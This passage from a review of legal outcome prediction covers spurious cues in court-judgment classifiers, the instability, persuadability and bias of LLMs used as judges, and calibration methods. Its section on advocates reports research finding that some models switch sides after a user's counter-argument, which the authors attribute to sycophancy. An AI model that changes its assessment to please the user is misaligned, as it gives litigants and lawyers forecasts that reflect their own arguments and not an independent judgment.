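Here $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is the classifier's error, $L_k$ is the error of discriminator $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets the weight of the penalty for that cue. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as the discriminators' errors rise. If the training succeeds, the numbers no longer contain information about the state, so the classifier cannot use it.

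To see whether the model now relied on better grounds, the researchers compared it with paragraphs that legal experts had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked eight paragraphs in a case, they took the eight that most influenced the prediction and counted how many were the same. They did this for four prediction tasks. The table shows two of them: predicting whether there was any violation, and predicting which articles the state had violated. The second of these used a newer dataset without inadmissible cases. All figures are out of 100:

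| Model | Any violation: macro-F1 | Agreement with expert | Which articles: macro-F1 | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs picked at random | – | 28.2 | – | 36.7 |
| Original model | 81.2 | 29.7 | 58.8 | 40.1 |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 82.7 | 31.5 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
| Also penalised for state | 81.2 | 33.4 | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| Also penalised for length | 82.0 | 33.6 | 58.9 | 43.1 |
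| Also penalised for words | 82.0 | 33.8 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| Penalised for all three | 81.5 | 34.5 | 58.1 | 46.0 |

The full remedy barely reduced accuracy, so the model evidently did not need these cues. Its agreement with the expert improved, but from a very low level. On the first task, the original model chose paragraphs hardly better than chance, and even after the full remedy, about two thirds of its top paragraphs were not ones the expert had chosen. The samples were small, with 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second, and the methods for measuring a paragraph's influence are themselves flawed. The researchers suspect that the model partly shifted to other cues that their procedure could not find.

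Penalising the model for encoding the state lowered the score on the second task by two points, more than either of the other single penalties. Some governments have a recurring problem, such as overcrowded prisons, so a model trained not to encode the state may also lose facts about the prisons.

The results also depend heavily on the specialist's list of irrelevant words. She listed a word if it could not, by itself, be part of legal reasoning. She included "religious" because she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word in "religious freedom". For predicting which articles the state had violated, she also listed "arrested" and "detained", although Article 5 of the Convention is about detention. Another lawyer might well have judged all three words relevant.

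### Brackets, small words and names

Some cues are too trivial for an expert to think of. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tested LEGAL-BERT on Strasbourg cases by hiding single words and punctuation marks. In one case, hiding an opening square bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of Articles 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14, which cover liberty, religion, expression, assembly and discrimination. In another, hiding the word "the" added a violation of Article 5 to the predicted violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture.

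Such reversals seem to be rare for LEGAL-BERT. In the paper's results table, hiding a punctuation mark changed 0.18% of the model's predictions, and hiding an article such as "the" changed 0.21%. The paper's text gives a figure of at least 14.4% of judgments, which is inconsistent with the table. Hiding a punctuation mark changed 8.4% of predictions by Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents. Even a low rate matters if it applies to each edit separately, since a typical facts section contains hundreds of punctuation marks.

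Chen and colleagues also report that the words with the most influence on LEGAL-BERT were mainly punctuation marks and function words. Such words are so common that they would also dominate a random selection, so this finding is weaker evidence of reliance on irrelevant cues than it seems. Function words also sometimes carry information. Zambrano (2025) points out in *The Judge Variable* that France's Cour de cassation introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the ruling.

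Names are a more obvious worry. When Chalkidis and colleagues looked at which words one of their networks focused on, they found "bruises" and "concussion", but also "Kharkiv" and the name of its police station. They therefore ran a program that recognises names over the whole dataset and replaced each one with its type, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION". Then they trained and tested the models again:

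| Model | Macro-F1 with names | Macro-F1 without names |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Recurrent network reading the text as one sequence | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| Recurrent network reading paragraph by paragraph | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| BERT reading paragraph by paragraph | 82.0 | 80.1 |

Only BERT's score fell substantially, by two points, which the researchers took as a sign of bias. They suggest that BERT can adapt more freely to the vocabulary of the training cases, including demographic information, because training also changes how it represents each word.

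But the drop is hard to interpret. Programs of this kind usually recognise dates and sums of money as well as names. If the masking removed these too, BERT was missing facts that a court may properly consider, such as how long the applicant spent in detention. The masking also left plenty of demographic information in the text, because words such as "he" and "she" are not names. The small drops for the other models show that they could predict almost as well without names, but not that they made no use of names when the text included them.

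### When the judge's identity is a useful cue

A judge's name can help predict the outcome of a case, even though it is not a legal reason for that outcome. Zambrano cites a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a model given only the surnames of the Strasbourg judges was right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Judges' surnames may help classifiers predict decisions partly for reasons that have little to do with the judges' personal views. The judge elected for the respondent state sits on every Chamber that hears a case against it, so the surnames indicate the state. They also indicate roughly when the Court decided the case, because judges serve limited terms.

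Zambrano's own study is about French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate, an area where the law gives judges a great deal of discretion. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight LLM from Meta, extracted facts from 10,306 cases, such as what each parent asked for and what the child preferred. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a pooled model on the rulings of everyone else. The judge's own model beat the pooled model for all 13 judges with random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and for 9 of the 13 with two other methods.

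The highest score, an F1 of 92.9, comes from only 63 test rulings. In a second run, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, the same judge's model scored 86.5, below the pooled model's 88.6. The test may also have favoured the judges' own models. Zambrano set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, and one case can produce rulings on several children, who will often get the same arrangement. If one child's ruling was in the training data and a sibling's was in the test, only the judge's own model had been trained on that family's case.

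Differences between judges can also reflect which cases they get. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which the judge's identity predicted asylum decisions better than the legal grounds did. But vulnerable claimants came disproportionately before judges who rarely granted asylum, so the judge's identity was also correlated with the claimant's vulnerability.

Whether a model should use the judge's identity depends on what the prediction is for. A lawyer who knows which judge will hear an appeal would want the forecast to reflect that, because it affects whether to settle. A court that used the same forecast to help decide the appeal would be treating one judge's habits as a reason to rule against somebody. A researcher who wants to know whether judges treat like cases alike has to study the effect of the judge's identity.

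Since 2019, French law has prohibited anyone from reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano replaced the names with code words before linking any judge to an outcome.

The cues in this section therefore fall into different groups:

| Cue | Does it help to forecast a new case? | May a court rely on it? |
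|---|---|---|
| The word "represented" | No, it reflects the layout of finished texts | No |
| The judge's identity | Yes, if the user knows it in advance and may lawfully use it | No |
| The respondent state | Yes, while the pattern lasts | No |
| The length of a detention | Yes | Yes, where the law makes it relevant |

A supplier who claims to have removed all spurious cues should therefore specify the use for which those cues are spurious. For example, removing the respondent state may make a forecast less accurate for an applicant who only wants to know their chance of winning.

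### How to test for spurious cues

The easiest test is to train a model on only the suspected cue, as with the judges' surnames. If the text's length alone predicts the outcome well, any model that reads the text could be relying on length, though the test doesn't show whether a given model does. If the model is based on counts of words and phrases, the tester can also check the weight it gives each one. Watson and colleagues did this in their Employment Tribunal study and found that phrases hinting at the result were more likely than others to have very large weights. This check doesn't work on BERT, which has no single weight for each phrase.

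Masking means hiding a cue from the model. Testers can do this after training to see whether the model relied on the cue, or they can retrain without the cue to see whether a model can perform as well without it. Hiding the Strasbourg paragraph numbers from the trained model lowered its performance by 30 points, but retraining without them did not lower performance. A tester who had only retrained would have concluded that paragraph numbers didn't matter, although the original model depended on them.

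Masking a word to test whether a model relies on it can miss substitutes. If the tester hides "Türkiye" in the case of the prisoner's printouts, "Kocaeli" still identifies the country. Masking can also make a model seem to rely on a word when it doesn't, since the model may do badly only because it wasn't trained on texts with gaps.

Swapping replaces a cue with an alternative, such as "Ukraine" with "Norway" or "he" with "she", and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the prediction changes, the swapped word caused the change. Swapping leaves no gaps in the text, but a text in which the police in Kharkiv answer to the Norwegian government is unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still have identified Ukraine from the names of towns, courts and statutes. Swapping works better for gender if the complaint itself doesn't depend on gender,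 because a careful tester can change every pronoun, title and first name.

A tester can also hold out a whole state, court or judge, training the model on the others and testing it on the one left out. Zambrano did this with judges. A random forest trained on one judge's rulings scored 83.5 on that judge's test rulings but 66.9 on those of a colleague in another city. Such a drop shows that what the model learned does not carry over well, but the cause may be a different mix of families rather than a different judge. Holding out a state would not have exposed the word "represented", because that cue comes from the Strasbourg court's own layout and works just as well for a state left out of training.

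All these tests look for cues that a model should not use. To test whether it uses the facts it should, the tester has to write cases, as Bench-Capon did, in which one legally important fact changes and the rest stay the same. This is easy for a missed deadline, because any employment lawyer can say what should happen when a claim arrives a day late without an excuse. It is much harder in the prisoner's case, where the question was whether withholding 61 printed pages was proportionate, because lawyers may disagree about which change in the facts should reverse the result.

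## How wording, advocacy and party identity sway language models

A trained classifier may rely on irrelevant cues, but it always gives the same output for the same text. An LLM that reads a case and writes an answer can change its answer when a user repeats the question, rephrases it, puts the other party's arguments first or changes a party's name.

### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented, so both sides had a serious argument. OpenAI's o1 reduced each case to five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The researchers sent the same text to each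 of three models 20 times and asked which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. They called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers were not all the same.

| Model | Cases with changing answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

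They also tried o1 on 50 of the cases, and its answer changed on 14. OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1, so some variation is inevitable.

The measure is strict, since one different answer in 20 runs counts as inconsistency. If a model gives the rarer answer 5% of the time, that answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but someone who asks once will get the usual answer 95% of the time. A split of 14 to 6 is more serious, because three users in ten would get the opposite advice from the other seven, and nothing in the answer would warn them. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the same model could decide either way.

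The companies don't publish how they run these models, so the cause is uncertain. One possibility is that servers add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. If two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

Repeating the question and taking the majority answer would remove much of the randomness, but the majority can still be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most stable model, agreed with the court barely more often than a coin toss would. Only 24 of the 500 cases were unstable for all three models, so the instability seems to depend more on the model than on the case. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that these questions required a model to weigh all the issues in a case. A narrower question, such as what a word in a statute means, might give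 different results.

Newer models seem to answer more consistently. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave models the facts of 15 hard cases. GPT-5.1 gave its usual answer 93% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks from Korean courts, such as summarising a judgment or picking out the legal issues. It asked the models whether statements were true, repeating each prompt five times. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4's remaining shortfall came mainly from answers that varied between runs.

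The same benchmark compared neutral instructions with leading ones, which suggested, for instance, that a lower court was right when a higher court had overruled it. In this comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. A lawyer who wants a forecast should therefore ask in neutral terms, without saying which side they represent.

### Stronger and weaker advocates

Suttle and Lillis tested how far an LLM's decision depends on who writes the arguments. They used five cases each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court, all with at least one dissent. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case. The judges were 20 configurations of these and other LLMs, including some models run at two reasoning settings. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and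 one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If only the merits of the case counted, each advocate would win about half of its trials. Persuadability measures how far the results depart from that:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of trials two advocates each won against the other, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 out of 100, $p$ is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the choice of advocate makes no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always wins.

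Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, and GPT-4o, the weakest. The table shows five of the judges, with the win rate for each judge's most unequal pair:

| Judge model | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when order was reversed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
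|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A model can score low in the first column because it decides the case independently or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide on the facts alone, then added an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result in a fresh prompt. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time, so independent judgment does not explain its low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer only 7% of the time.

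This one-sided test resembles a lawyer pasting in a draft submission and asking who will win. With some models, the answer will mostly reflect the draft. Arguing with the model in the same conversation can sway it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides 55% of the time, instead of 11%, when the prompt also included its own first answer followed by a user's argument against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1, however, changed sides slightly less often when the prompt included its first answer.

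Zero persuadability would be the wrong goal, because the law gives each party a right to be heard, and that right is worth little if nothing a party says can change the result. But a judge also has to reach an independent decision. In a set of cases where evenly matched sides would each win half the time, a litigant with the weaker advocate would win only 28% of the time with GPT-5.1 as judge. If the stronger advocate costs more, the richer party can buy that advantage.

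Suttle and Lillis do not say what the right level would be, and regard it as partly a political question. Good barristers presumably win some cases that bad ones would lose, but Suttle and Lillis did not run the experiment on human judges, so these figures cannot show whether an LLM is more or less impressionable than the judge it would assist.

### Which argument comes first

For the order test, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in all the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Some judge models favoured one position. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, chose the party it read about first only 35% of the time. GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting chose the first party 51% of the time, but its result changed in 58% of trials, compared with about half for a coin toss. Checking only whether a model favours the first or second party would have missed this.

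Some results would have changed even without the reversal, because the models are unstable. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order also matters, since reversing it changed results more often than the models departed from their usual answers when given only the facts. But that comparison understates how often instability alone could change a result, because two runs can differ if either produces the rarer answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its lower reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so it could disagree with itself in up to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 20%, of pairs of runs. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its results, so order may not have affected it at all. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, well below the 18% of results that changed.

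A user can easily run both orders. If the answers differ, the model has not provided a usable forecast for that case.

### Legal content or rhetoric

A judge is right to change their mind when one side raises a point of law that the other missed, but less clearly right to do so when one side simply wrote better. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two causes by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed points, the summary should have helped them catch up. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

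They also had a model argue against itself, giving the summary to only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32. GPT-4o gained more from it than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing more points. Legal content therefore has some effect. The small gain does not prove that rhetoric explains the rest, because the advocates may have found most of the arguments without the summary.

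Most judge models were also more persuadable on the US cases than on the Irish ones. The researchers expected this if the content of the arguments matters, since LLMs contain more information about US law and should be better at telling strong arguments about it from weak ones. But with only five cases per country, the difference may come from the particular cases.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The judge models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced about 90, so their choices are a weak standard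 for assessing the judge models.

The advocate who made more separate points won 59% of the time before Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, but 43–45% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. An advocate who knew which model a court used could therefore adapt the submission to that model without improving the case.

### Changing a party and nothing else

Swapping, the test used to find irrelevant cues in classifiers, can also show whether a party's identity affects an LLM's answer. Researchers give the model two versions of a case separately, changing only the party's identity, and call the two versions a counterfactual pair.

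Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, did this with a Czech divorce. In shortened form, one description reads:

*Adam and Eve married in 2010 and live in Brno with a daughter and a son. Eve took parental leave with both children and returned to full-time work in 2019. Adam is 42 and takes home CZK 59,000 a month. Eve is 39 and takes home CZK 55,000. For three years, Eve has injured the other parent at least once a month, leaving bruises.*

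The other description is the same except for the names:

*Parent1 and Parent2 married in 2010 and live in Brno with a daughter and a son. Parent2 took parental leave with both children and returned to full-time work in 2019. Parent1 is 42 and takes home CZK 59,000 a month. Parent2 is 39 and takes home CZK 55,000. For three years, Parent2 has injured the other parent at least once a month, leaving bruises.*

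The researchers asked four models what percentage of the time the children should spend with each parent, 20 times per description. They also made the pair in which Adam, or Parent1, is the violent one. These are the average shares for the violent parent:

| Model | Eve | Parent2 | Adam | Parent1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 22% | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 30% | 27% | 29% |
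| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41% | 40% | 35% | 34% |

Adding the name Eve raised Claude Haiku 4.5's share by 38 percentage points, while adding the name Adam hardly changed it. Gemini and Llama gave nearly the same shares with and without the names. GPT-5 nano's averages differed, but its individual answers varied so much that the difference is weak evidence.

Comparing Eve with Adam would be misleading, because Eve also took the parental leave. In another version, one parent moves the children to Prague without the other's consent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that parent the children 70% of the time if it was Eve and 29% if it was Adam. When Eve was called Parent2 and Adam Parent1, the rates were similar, at 65% and 34%. The model may have relied on who had looked after the children, which a court could properly consider, or it may have inferred that Parent2 was the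 mother.

These results are preliminary because they come from one family, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, and 13% of the answers had no usable percentage. Strangely, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a mother who physically abused her children 67% of the parenting time on average, but gave Parent2 only 3%. The answers for the mother varied enormously, which could happen if the model or the software sometimes mixed up the two parents' shares. That would be hard to check because the researchers generally kept only the extracted figures.

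Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, used the method on a much larger scale. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 characteristics, such as the defendant's gender and the level of the court, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out cases where a characteristic matters legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The models set the prison sentence. At a temperature of zero, changing one characteristic changed the output for about 18% of documents on average.

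Some of these changes will have been ordinary instability, so to detect bias, the researchers looked for sentences that moved consistently in one direction. They tested 96 values of the characteristics, about ten of which would look significant at the 10% level by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. When the defendant's gender had a significant effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with a rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found the same patterns in human decisions.

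The models whose prison sentences were closest to the real ones showed more bias, probably because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. As with the judge's identity, a pattern that improves a forecast may be one that a court must not rely on. But these models would forecast poorly, since they missed the real sentence by an average of 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized and did not use reasoning, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

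*TriBench-Ko* includes a newer model and tests preparatory work instead of sentencing. The two versions in each pair differ in a person's gender, nationality, regional origin or social status. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.85 on these pairs and GPT-4o had 0.78. Changes of gender were the hardest for the best models. The score also falls when a model gets both versions wrong, so bias does not explain the whole shortfall.

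### How judges do on the same tests

People are biased too, so the models' results need to be compared with people's. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, compared five models with earlier findings about people. One test was for the virtuous-victim effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. The models rated the character of a student whose classmate borrows her iPad and either returns it or breaks it. They rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke it, while people rated her 0.5 points higher.

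Liu also tested for halo effects, in which one impressive quality affects unrelated judgments:

| What changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious employer in a discrimination case | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3.1 times as high |
| Doctor instead of receptionist as the thief | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| Expert witness from Ohio State instead of Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

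The models did better with the expert witness and, in most cases, with the employer. People also judged a sexual assault victim less favourably if she had at first consented to intimacy. The models did not, but the evidence for this is limited because only two models rated both versions, and both gave the maximum of nine points each time. The human figures come from separate studies with different materials, mostly on people who are not judges. The models' answers also varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the case against the prestigious employer ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

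In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges decided sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied significantly less than the judges' did. This consistency is an advantage if the aim is to treat like cases alike, but a model that is always too harsh would also be consistent. The comparison is also uneven, because asking one model many times is more like questioning a single judge repeatedly than questioning 123 different judges.

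The closest comparison is an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed for people, in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who took part in the same experiment responded like GPT-4o.

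GPT-4o did better than the judges if judges should follow precedent and ignore how likeable a defendant is. Posner and Saran are not convinced that judges should, and suggest that experienced judges may depart from the rules because they recognise when applying them strictly would be unjust. The experiment used one case and about eight judges per version, so it cannot settle the question.

GPT-4o's lack of response to sympathy is a weakness when it is used to predict decisions. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran also asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but it still followed precedent. A lawyer whose client has a weak legal position but a moving story would get a forecast that doesn't account for the story, even though it may influence the judge.

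## Whether a predicted probability can be believed

A prediction that a client has a 70% chance of winning can be sound even if the client loses, because about three in ten such clients should lose. A lawyer can check the figure only by collecting many predictions of about 70% and counting how many of those clients won. The model is well calibrated if about 70% of them did and its other predictions match their results equally well.

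### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each case, the tester takes the outcome that the model rates as likelier and the probability it gives that outcome, known as its confidence. The tester then sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps:

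$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \, \lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model predicts 20 employment claims:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
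| 70–90% | 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Over 90% | 5 | 0.96 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.09. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins, but one more correct prediction in the middle bin would have closed that bin's gap. Small test sets make models look worse calibrated than they are. If a perfectly calibrated model made 200 predictions, spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.07.

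The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the model's confidence in each of the 20 claims equalled the average for that claim's bin, the model would score 0.236, which is hardly any better.

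*ConfidenceBench* (2026) points out that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If the true chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast. With a true chance of 70%, answering 70% scores 0.21 on average, while answering 90% scores 0.25, which is worse.

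A program can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being able to tell one case from another. In Saka's 1,000 Strasbourg test cases, 89.8% were violations, so a program that gave every case an 89.8% chance of a violation would have an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC together with ECE and the Brier score.

### Good ranking, bad probabilities

A model can also rank cases perfectly but give probabilities that are too high. Suppose it gives two applicants who won a 97% and a 96% chance of winning, and two who lost a 92% and a 91% chance. It ranks both winners above both losers, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But its average forecast is 94%, and only half of the applicants won.

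In Saka's results, a word-count model that averaged its scores for the paragraphs of each case had an AUROC of 0.834 on the 1,000 cases and a Brier score of 0.111. The program that always answers 89.8% would have an AUROC of 0.5 but a better Brier score, 0.092. A lawyer who wants to know which of two clients has the stronger case would do better with the word-count model. But the fixed answer would be a closer estimate, on average, of each client's chance of winning, unless someone first corrects the model's probabilities.

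### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which has four steps:

1. Set aside cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
2. Record the model's raw score $z$ for each case, before the model converts it into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%.
3. Divide all the scores by the same number $T$, and look for the $T$ whose probabilities best fit the known outcomes.
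4. Use that $T$ for every later case.

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. For example, a $T$ of 5.5 turns 99% into 70%. The order of the cases stays the same, and no probability crosses 50%, so accuracy and AUROC don't change. (An LLM's temperature setting uses the same division, but for a different purpose.)

*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) tested temperature scaling on four BERT-type models that predicted the outcome of US class actions from the plaintiffs' allegations. The models were only 65–66% accurate. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.23 and 0.28, about what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 90% confidence every time. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to between 0.02 and 0.05, so the models' confidence now reflected that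 they were still wrong about a third of the time.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a model that is biased towards one outcome. If the model gives a 70% chance of a violation where 40% would be right, no value of $T$ will bring the figure below 50%.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Another approach is to test how easily a prediction changes. Developers often train neural networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units in each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. They normally turn dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

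1. Run the case through the network with a random selection of units switched off.
2. Repeat this many times, with a new selection each time.
3. Average the probabilities and measure how much they vary.

Suppose a model predicts each of two cases four times, with different units active in each run. It gives 95%, 50%, 90% and 45% for the first case, and 72%, 69%, 71% and 68% for the second. Both sets average 70%, but the first prediction deserves less trust because it depends much more on which units are active. In *BayesJudge*, Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024) built a legal prediction model on this principle and used the Brier score to assess its confidence.

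A prediction can be wrong even when the runs agree closely. If a network has learned that the word "represented" goes with "no violation", nearly all the runs may rely on that word and give the same wrong answer.

### When the base rate changes

A model's probabilities also depend on how common each outcome was in its training cases. Suppose 90% of the judgments it learned from found a violation, but a lawyer uses it on cases where only half involve one. Correcting for this difference uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 90% means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

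By Bayes' rule, the odds for a case are the base rate's odds, called the prior odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio $L$. This ratio is how much more often a text like this one occurs among violations than among non-violations:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{model}} = \text{prior odds}_{\text{old}} \times L$$

If $L$ is the same in both settings, the lawyer can divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

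$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{model}} \times \frac{\text{prior odds}_{\text{new}}}{\text{prior odds}_{\text{old}}}$$

For a prediction of 0.9, the model's odds are 9, the old prior odds are 9 and the new ones are 1. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 50%. The model had found nothing in the text that pointed either way, and its 90% was just the base rate. Other predictions change as follows:

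| Model's probability of a violation | Where half the cases are violations |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% |

A 70% prediction of a violation therefore becomes a prediction of no violation. Saka shows that a mismatched base rate can leave predictions poorly calibrated. A method of combining evidence that assumed the 89.8% base rate had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.46 on a sample in which half the cases were violations.

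The correction fails if the new cases are of a different kind from those in the training data. For example, a model trained only on the Strasbourg court's judgments has learned how violations differ from non-violations, which doesn't help it recognise an application that arrived too late. Someone who has not yet applied therefore can't correct the model's prediction just by adjusting for the many applications the court rejects. A similar problem arises when settled cases are missing from the training data. When an LLM writes a probability as text, there is no known training base rate to divide out, so the user would have to test the LLM on a sample of the relevant cases and use the results to recalibrate its probabilities.

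### How design choices affect a classifier's confidence

In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) compared 80 versions of a classifier for Strasbourg cases on each of three tasks. Each version combined one of five encoders, one of four ways of measuring confidence and one of four training methods. One task was to identify the articles the applicant relied on. The other two were to predict which articles the Court found violated, one with a list of the articles at issue and one without.

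They measured whether wrong predictions had lower confidence than right ones, but did not report expected calibration error (ECE). One of their measures, refinement, compares every right prediction with every wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the wrong one had higher confidence. A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can score well on refinement and still give 95% confidence to predictions that are right 80% of the time.

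Monte Carlo dropout did better on every task and measure than the usual method, which takes the highest probability as the confidence. Its drawback is the computation needed to run each case many times.

The texts used to pre-train the encoder mattered too. The general-purpose BERT was the worst at ranking its errors. Among the legal encoders of the same size, InCaseLawBERT was the best and LEGAL-BERT the worst. InCaseLawBERT was pre-trained on Indian and US cases but none from Strasbourg, while LEGAL-BERT had the largest share of Strasbourg text. Santosh and colleagues suspect that encoders pick up spurious cues from Strasbourg judgments even before fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the existing encoders they used also differ in other ways. InCaseLawBERT was also the least accurate of the five, so choosing it for its confidence estimates would mean accepting more wrong predictions.

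One study found that larger models tended to be overconfident, but its evidence is a single pair of models, the base and large versions of an encoder called LexLM. The large version was more accurate, and on the easiest task it ranked its errors better than any other encoder, but it lost that advantage when it had to predict violations.
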